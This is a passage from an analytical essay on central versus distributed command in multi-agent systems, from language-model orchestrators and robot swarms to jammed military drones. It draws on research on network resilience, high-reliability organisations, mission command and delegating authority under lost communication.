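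Zhu and colleagues give one reason why these figures may overstate the problem. When a worker fails, the orchestrator can often recover by changing the plan. But this gives it more to keep track of, and if it then loses track, the failure counts against the orchestrator even though a worker's mistake came first.

The researchers then tested many models as orchestrators of seven workers on 679 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks, 44.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the most individual steps right (60.8%) but completed only 29.3% of the tasks. GPT-5 completed 11.7%.

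More reasoning made some orchestrators worse. When Zhu and colleagues set GPT-5 to reason less, it used about 69% fewer tokens, and its share of correct steps rose from 25.1% to 30.2%. Turning off Qwen3-Max's reasoning also helped. The researchers suggest that long reasoning draws a model's attention away from the workers' reports and the original instructions. That is plausible, but the experiment varied only the amount of reasoning, so other explanations remain possible. Newer models may also handle long records better.

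In 2025, Cemri and colleagues classified failures in 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems. As Parakhin reports their results, the systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. Design faults, such as unclear instructions or roles, made up 44.2% of the failures. Another 32.3% arose between agents, for example when they misunderstood each other. The remaining category, inadequate checking of the results, made up about 23.5%.

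An orchestrator is often responsible for giving clear instructions and checking results, so the taxonomy is consistent with the idea that the orchestrator is a bottleneck. But the taxonomy also covers chains such as ChatDev, and it doesn't show how often a single agent would have failed on the same tasks.

Kim and colleagues found that, on web browsing, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers in all three model families. With Claude models, the scores were 42% and 37%. If the orchestrator is the bottleneck, a team should gain most from using its best model there, but they found no sign of this. The gaps were only two to five percentage points on 100 tasks, but they are a reason not to spend the whole budget on the orchestrator.

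### How many agents can one commander direct?

A commander's attention limits the size of its team. Suppose it must attend to each subordinate once a minute, for three seconds each time. It can then direct 60 / 3, or 20, subordinates, a number known as its span of control. If each of those 20 commands 20 agents, the force grows to 400, and a third tier would allow 8,000.

Each tier of command adds delay. With a single commander, an agent waits 30 seconds on average for its turn to report and gets a new order straight away. With two tiers, the report waits about 30 seconds for the lower commander and another 30 for the top one. The new order then waits 30 more until the lower commander gets back to that agent. The average delay is 90 seconds, and a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 900 metres in that time. The longest delay is three minutes.

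The hierarchy also loses detail. Suppose a commander can read 100 words in three seconds, or 2,000 a minute. With 400 agents to cover, the top commander can read only five words a minute about each. If every group loses one drone to the same new weapon, each lower commander might report "one loss, mission continuing". The top commander would learn of 20 small losses but not that the same weapon caused them all.

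Lower commanders can avoid much of the delay by deciding routine matters themselves, but the centre then has less direct control. Agents can also report only when they need help. If each agent needs attention once every ten minutes, one commander can direct nearly 200 of them. But if all 200 need help at once, the commander takes ten minutes to deal with them all. Waymo's cars similarly had to queue for its remote helpers during the San Francisco blackout.

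A computer may need far less than three seconds for a simple order, but a language-model orchestrator has to read and write text, and so far it seems able to manage only a few agents. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents. The weaker of two Gemini models did best with seven, while the stronger one's centralised team gained little beyond five. The number of turns also grows faster than the team. A curve fitted to smaller teams predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, though the extrapolation may not hold.

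### Does the commander need the best plan?

In the discussion under *Postmodern Warfare*, TLW pointed out that finding the best plan for many agents can be computationally intractable, meaning the work grows too fast for any realistic computer. Suppose each drone can make one of five moves. Choosing a single move for each of ten drones then means comparing 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second finishes in a hundredth of a second, but it needs more than 26 hours for 20 drones and about 30,000 years for 30.

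Good algorithms can skip most of the combinations in many practical problems. But for some, including sliding-block puzzles like TLW's example, no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Without a commander, finding the best joint plan is generally even harder when each agent acts on its own partial information.

The commenter who described the drone force would accept a good plan found by informed guessing, as people often do in practical planning. A parcel company doesn't need the shortest route for its vans, since one that is 3% longer still gets the parcels delivered.

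A hierarchy is a way of approximating the best plan. If a commander splits 20 drones into two groups of ten and plans for each group separately, the 26-hour search becomes two searches that each take a hundredth of a second. In exchange, the commander gives up any plan that depends on close cooperation between the groups. This matters little if the groups are clearing buildings in different streets, but a lot if they have to pass through the same alley. The experiments on language-model teams show a similar contrast between financial research, which divides easily, and crafting, which doesn't.

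Guessing works better when good plans are common. If one plan in 100 is good, the chance that 300 random guesses include at least one good plan is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If blocked streets leave only one good plan in a million, the chance falls to 0.03%. The commenter's reply is reasonable for open ground but much weaker for a crowded city, especially when an enemy can choose which streets to block. A commander that runs out of guesses in a city needs an order that is safe without a plan, such as telling the drones to hold their positions.

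## Can a system keep central command and still survive losing it?

Someone has to give even an order to hold position. If the commander is lost, the agents need a replacement or a way to work without one, and both depend on which agents can still communicate with each other.

### Thirteen agents, three networks

Suppose a designer connects 13 agents in a star, a tree or a ring. In the star, one commander has a direct link to each of 12 workers. In the tree, a root commands three leaders, each of which commands three workers. In the ring, every agent is linked only to its two neighbours, and no agent is in command.

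One agent then fails at random. In the star, it is usually a worker, and the others carry on. But there is a 1 in 13 chance that it is the commander, which cuts off all 12 survivors from the centre. On average, a failure cuts off 12/13, or about 0.9, agents. In the tree, losing the root cuts off 12 agents and losing any of the three leaders cuts off three workers, so the average is (12 + 3 × 3)/13, or about 1.6.

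By this measure the extra tier makes the system more fragile, because more agents depend on a middle-tier leader. But the measure counts an agent as lost once it can't reach the root, even if it can still work. When an enemy destroys the root, the 12 remaining agents are isolated in the star, but in the tree they form three groups of four, each with its own leader. If we count only agents left with no group to work in, the average falls to 0.7 for the tree (3 × 3/13) and stays at 0.9 for the star. The middle tier is worth having only if its leaders can do something useful without the root.

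A ring of 13 agents survives the loss of any one, because the other 12 still form an unbroken line. Losing a second agent at random splits that line five times out of six.

| | Star | Tree | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Agents cut off from the top by one random loss | 0.9 | 1.6 | no top |
| Left after losing the top node | 12 lone agents | three groups of four | no top |
| Longest route for a message | 2 links | 4 links | 6 links |

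The designer can also add links to the tree. Three more would connect the leaders to each other, so that the 12 survivors of an attack on the root could still communicate and choose a new root. Another nine would give each worker a second leader. No single loss would then isolate any remaining node, but the network would need 24 links instead of 12.

### Random damage and aimed damage

Paul Baran, a RAND Corporation engineer, studied the same choice in 1964 for a communications network meant to survive a nuclear attack. He compared centralised networks (stars), decentralised networks (several stars joined together) and distributed networks, in which each station has links to several neighbours. He simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations and counted the surviving stations still connected to the largest remaining group. When the network had about three times as many links as stations, giving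 each station about six neighbours, even a heavy attack cut off hardly any stations beyond those it destroyed.

Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási showed in 2000 that networks in which a few hubs have far more links than the other nodes can withstand random failures much better than targeted attacks on the hubs. On a map of the Internet with about 6,200 nodes, removing 2.5% of them at random barely changed the average route length between the rest, while removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it.

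John Doyle and colleagues objected in 2005 that the most connected routers on the real Internet are at its edges, where losing them does much less damage. This is a good objection to the Internet example, but a command tree does have its hubs in the middle. An enemy who can recognise the root can target it instead of relying on the one chance in 13.

Baran's network only carries messages. If a drone force uses such a network to carry orders from one headquarters, the orders can travel around damaged parts of the network, but they stop when the headquarters is destroyed. A designer therefore also has to decide who may give orders when the headquarters can't.

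### Perrow's dilemma

Some systems may have no good way to do both. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow describes how two or more small failures can interact in ways that no designer anticipated and no procedure or training covers. These interactions can defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly reaches the others, the failures can cascade and bring it down.

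Perrow saw that tight coupling and complex interactions call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling leaves no time to consult or improvise, so everyone must carry out a prepared response at once, which requires central control. When interactions are complex, the centre doesn't understand what is happening, so the people nearest the problem must investigate and improvise. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so central control suits it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its departments can run themselves. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so it needs central control and local discretion at the same time.

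Central command can itself create coupling between vehicles. Two robotaxis on opposite sides of San Francisco normally have almost no effect on each other, but during the 2025 blackout, every Waymo car that requested help lengthened the wait for the others. Each car also faced its own crossing, which required judgement on the spot.

In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) recommends breaking such systems into units joined by monitored links, and accepts that this is less efficient. In the tree of 13, for example, a designer could let each leader run its group of four and allow only a few kinds of message between groups. A fault in one group would then have fewer ways to reach the others. In *Normal Accidents*, a piece in The Montreal Review that looks back on his book, Perrow suggested that if a system of this kind could also cause a catastrophe, perhaps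 it shouldn't exist.

### The reply from aircraft carriers

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts thought they had found organisations that could keep central command and still survive losing it. They spent time aboard American aircraft carriers, whose crews land jets on a short, moving runway among fuel and live bombs. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) reports that a carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper, but its crew usually runs flight operations as if the organisation were flat. Officers from different units settle the next day's flying by argument, and a superior decides only if they deadlock, which is rare.

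Authority shifts furthest down the hierarchy in an emergency. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck must halt flight operations immediately, without asking anyone, if something looks dangerous. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong. Research on other emergency services found the same shift. According to APSF (2003), a patient-safety newsletter, such organisations pass decisions down to the lowest level that can carry them out. For example, local emergency services completely restructure their response when an apparent garage fire turns out to involve hazardous materials.

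The carriers also keep spare capacity for decisions. Each unit normally works below its limit so that it can take on tasks from a unit that fails, a method Rochlin and colleagues call "stressing the survivor". With three equal units, each can normally run at no more than two thirds of its capacity. The alternative is to train people in jobs they don't normally do. Every task done in the centre from which officers direct the ship's fighting has a backup somewhere on the carrier or in the ships around it, although there is no second centre.

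By April 1987, according to their account, the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 landings with arresting cables, which required about a million separate settings of the machinery. None of the recorded setting errors had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years.

But the carriers' flexibility took a lot of practice. When the navy cut one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish preparing during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

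Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that aircraft carriers aren't a counterexample to Perrow's theory, because they aren't tightly coupled. The researchers who studied carriers were aboard in peacetime, when a carrier could delay an aircraft or send it elsewhere. Sailors may also abort a landing, but they can't order one. Local decisions can cause an accident when nobody coordinates them, even if each is reasonable. The paper's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, where the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable didn't know how their choices affected one another.

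The critics' objection about coupling is convincing, though some of their evidence is weak. They cite the grounding of the *Enterprise* as evidence of how combat affects a crew, but Rochlin and colleagues link it to a demanding exercise off San Diego. The critics are also right that a system designer can often reduce coupling, as air traffic controllers do by keeping aircraft far apart.

One-way authority, in which many agents can stop an operation but only a few can start one, is useful to a designer. A mistaken stop on an aircraft carrier usually means the pilot makes another approach, so the navy can give everyone the power to stop. But stopping was part of the harm when robotaxis blocked roads in Wuhan and San Francisco.

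### Orders that include the reason

Armies have tried to combine central command with local discretion for much longer than engineers have. In mission command, which grew out of the 19th-century Prussian army, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets them choose the method. The subordinates explain their plan so the commander can correct misunderstandings before they leave. If the situation changes and they can't reach the commander, they do whatever best serves the purpose of the order within those limits.

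Suppose the generals in the drone force order a group to hold a bridge until six o'clock so that a convoy can cross. The radio link then fails, and the group detects the convoy crossing two kilometres upstream. The group can move to protect the convoy if its orders included the reason for holding the bridge; otherwise it stays where it is.

The group may also be wrong about what it sees. Perhaps those vehicles are a decoy, and the real convoy reaches the bridge ten minutes after the drones have left. Changing the plan also makes it harder for friendly forces out of contact to predict what the group will do. In TLW's war game, two allied armies that lost their link doubled their chance of winning because they had agreed in advance on a shared guess. Mission command gives up some of that predictability to respond better to events.

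### Authority that passes down with time

*Resilient Command and Control* (Hostage and Broadwell, 2014) proposed a more formal arrangement for the US Air Force. General Gilmary Michael Hostage had commanded American air operations in the Middle East, where nobody seriously disrupted the radio networks, but he expected a stronger enemy to do so.

The proposal separates command from control. Command is the authority and responsibility of the air commander, and it always stays with the commander. Control is the work of coordinating aircraft, such as redirecting them to new targets. If a radar aircraft that helps manage the battle loses contact with headquarters for a set time, its crew takes over part of that work. The longer contact is lost, the more subordinates are allowed to do.

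| Time without contact | What subordinates do |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Coordinate aircraft under the current orders |
| More than a day | Carry out orders prepared for the next several days |
| Many days to weeks | Combine isolated units into a larger force, following the commander's earlier guidance |

Subordinates who lose contact with headquarters keep trying to restore it. The air commander can also hand over control deliberately, for example in a quiet sector, so that headquarters can concentrate on heavier fighting. Headquarters retains some powers however long contact is lost. For example, a pilot leading a politically sensitive strike can defend her aircraft without permission, but she can't attack until she receives the order.

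Hostage and Broadwell report no tests. They say the arrangement fails without trust, which they expect to come from shared training and experience. Trust in a machine would have to come from testing it in conditions where its link has failed.

If two radar aircraft lose contact with central command, each may also start directing the same fighters when its timer runs out. A designer can give them different waiting times, say 10 and 20 minutes, so that the second takes over only if it hasn't heard from the first. But this doesn't solve the problem of a partition among commanders, because when jamming separates the two aircraft, the second hears nothing and takes over as well.

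Hostage and Broadwell suggest sharing information through a "combat cloud" with no vital node, so that losing any one node only makes the shared picture a little older or less complete. Software would discard reports that disagree with the rest to protect against false data, but it could also discard a true report from the only scout in a position to see a new threat.

### Robots that replace their leader

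*Mergeable Nervous Systems for Robots* (2017), by Nithin Mathews and colleagues, describes a robot hierarchy that repairs itself. The small wheeled robots can physically attach to one another. When one joins a group, it gives control of its wheels and sensors to the robot at the top, which the researchers call the brain. Sensor readings travel up the tree of attached robots, and commands travel down. If the group splits, each part gets its own brain. If any robot fails, including the brain, the others can detach it and close the gap.

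The researchers demonstrated this with up to ten robots. A merged group could point at a coloured light and back away from it as a single body, whatever its shape.

Weixu Zhu and colleagues extended the idea in *Self-Organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) to flying and ground robots that cooperate without touching. The robots form a temporary hierarchy over wireless links, merge it with others or split it, and replace the robot at the top if it fails. They tested the method on real robots and in simulated swarms of up to 250, including runs in which many robots failed.

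In the tree of 13, if the root stops responding, the three leaders could choose one of themselves to replace it. The new root would keep its own three workers and add the other two leaders, so it would direct five agents instead of three. If a leader fails, its workers could attach themselves to another leader. Both changes restore the chain of command, but the remaining commanders have more to do.

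Other agents also have to do the lost agents' work. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, gives the example of drones mapping a large area, each responsible for one part. In a self-healing swarm, the survivors take over a missing drone's part. If one drone in ten is lost, each survivor has to cover 11% more ground. If four in ten are lost, each has to cover 67% more. As with the carriers, this puts more strain on the survivors, so the drones need spare battery charge from the start.

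Replacing a leader also takes time, which an enemy can exploit. Suppose a swarm needs 20 seconds to appoint a leader, and the enemy needs 60 seconds to find and destroy each new one. The swarm has a leader 75% of the time but loses one robot in each cycle. If the enemy can identify leaders by their heavier radio traffic and destroy each one in 10 seconds, the swarm has a leader only a third of the time.

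The experiments with real robots mainly dealt with members that break down or lose contact. A captured robot that claims to be the new leader is a harder problem, because a swarm that accepts replacements easily may also accept an impostor. Signed credentials would help, unless the enemy has captured a robot entitled to lead.

### Drones under jamming

Radio links have come under heavy attack in the war in Ukraine, and both sides have looked for ways to fight without them. In a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, a hit takes one or two drones instead of five to ten. The figures didn't come from a controlled trial, so other differences between the drones or their missions may explain part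 of the gain.

In many of these drones, a pilot chooses the target and the software steers only the last stretch, where jamming is often strongest. The drone has pre-delegated authority only to finish that attack.

Ukraine's security service attacked Russian airbases on 1 June 2025 with drones that its pilots controlled remotely. The service said that some of the drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route with the help of AI. Nobody outside the service has published a full account of how those drones performed compared with the rest.

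Small teams of drones are also being used in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones, one to scout the target and two to carry bombs. Teams of three are too small to show whether a command tree with several tiers would survive at the front.

Both armies have also kept central control by replacing the radio link on some drones with a thin optical fibre that trails behind them. Radio jamming can't affect the fibre, so the pilot stays in command until impact. The fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. But with the fibre, a single drone attacking within that range doesn't need to be given more authority.

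### How much harm can one lost link do?

Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) prove in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* that losing a minor link can cause more than minor harm.

In their model, each agent repeatedly chooses the action that gives it the best score, given what the others are doing. The designer has matched the scores to the team's goal, so that when an agent improves its own score, it improves the team's result equally. Agent 1 then loses sight of Agent 2 and has to estimate its score without knowing what Agent 2 is doing. The link is weak if Agent 2 makes little difference to Agent 1's score U₁. Whatever actions a₁ and a₃ the other agents take, a change from a₂ to a₂′ by Agent 2 satisfies

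|U₁(a₁, a₂, a₃) − U₁(a₁, a₂′, a₃)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number and the team's best possible result is 1.

A small example shows how Agent 1 can go wrong. Suppose a drone has to turn left or right, and its score depends slightly on where its partner is:

| | Partner in the north | Partner in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 3 | 0 |
| Turn left | 1 | 4 |

The partner is in the north, so the drone should turn right. But if it can't see its partner, left looks better by every obvious rule, with a higher average (2.5 against 1.5), maximum (4 against 3) and minimum (1 against 0).

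One such mistake does little harm when the link is weak, but another agent may react to it, and that reaction can lead to another mistake. Brown and colleagues construct cases in which the team ends up with almost nothing, however small ε is and whichever reasonable rule Agent 1 uses. This happens even if Agent 1 picks the rule after seeing the particular problem, or if the agents occasionally try other actions at random.

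They also prove a limit on the harm. If there are fewer than k combinations of actions, the agents experiment occasionally, and Agent 1's estimate stays between its lowest and highest possible scores, the team keeps at least 1 − 8ε(k − 1) of its best result. Three agents with two actions each have eight combinations, so k is 9, and with ε = 0.001 the team keeps at least 93.6%. But 13 agents with two actions each have 8,192 combinations, and with the same ε the formula guarantees nothing. To guarantee 90% for that team, ε would have to be below about 0.0000015.

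These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often anything like them occurs. The agents in the model also have no memory. A real drone could remember that its partner was in the north a second ago and turn right. That helps during a short interruption, but less as the memory gets older.

One of their results is more encouraging for systems with a single centre. If all agents share the same score and the unimportant agent is hidden from all the others, the team can still achieve at least 1 − ε of its best result, provided the others assume that the hidden agent will do whatever suits the team best. The outcome can be worse if the agent is hidden from only some of them, because agents with different information react to each other's choices. Brown and colleagues suggest that cutting an unreliable agent off from everyone might sometimes help, but they caution against using this as design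 advice without more research.

A designer who wants to let cut-off groups act should therefore test whole teams with one link missing at a time, including links that look unimportant. A team of 13 agents has 78 possible links, and simulation can cover them all.

### Powers that the centre no longer checks

The price of pre-delegated authority is that nobody can veto a mistake.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small signalling charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, later said that the exhausted captain believed war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, other officers, among them Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. Other veterans dispute parts of the story. If Orlov is right, the last check on that decision was a colleague in the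 same room. A group of identical agents with the same information might not include one that disagrees.

Whether to delegate a power depends on how often the agent would misuse it and how bad that would be. Suppose a wrong attack is 50 times as bad as a missed opportunity. Delegation is then worthwhile only if fewer than one in 51 attacks (about 2%) would be wrong. An error rate measured on ordinary days may be too low, because an enemy who can jam the link can arrange a scene that the agents are likely to misread and then force them to act alone.

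Annett and Giordano (2026) point out in *Losing the Loop* that as machines become more autonomous, human judgement moves from the moment of action to earlier decisions about design and limits. They propose compulsory human checks when an operation is about to escalate, and records that people can audit afterwards. Their essay reports no experiments. The checks need a working link, so a designer has to decide what the system does if a request gets no answer. The pilot in the Air Force proposal would not attack if it got no answer, which is the safest default for actions that nobody can undo.

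### Matching designs to conditions

Four conditions narrow the choice of arrangement: whether links are reliable, whether the agents can stop safely, whether someone will attack the system, and how far testing has shown that the agents can be trusted alone. The table gives a starting point for common combinations. In the last row, the agents can neither wait for the centre nor act safely without it. As in Perrow's hardest cases, the designer must then either change the system itself (for example, by making it smaller, separating its parts or adding a way to stop) or not build it.

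| Links | Safe way to stop | Hostile attack | Trust in the agents | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Yes | Unlikely | Low | Star with one commander; agents stop if they lose contact |
| Reliable | No | Unlikely | Low | Central command with several voting commanders and a simple backup controller |
| Unreliable | Yes | Unlikely | Moderate | Tree; leaders continue for a set time, then bring their groups to a safe stop |
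| Unreliable | No | Unlikely | High | Extra links, replaceable leaders, and control that passes down in stages |
| Unreliable | Yes | Likely | Low | Separate keys, narrow permissions that expire, and a safe stop that doesn't block others |
| Unreliable | No | Likely | High | Distributed network and mission command, with a quorum for irreversible actions |
| Unreliable | No | Likely | Low | None of these; change the system or don't deploy it |
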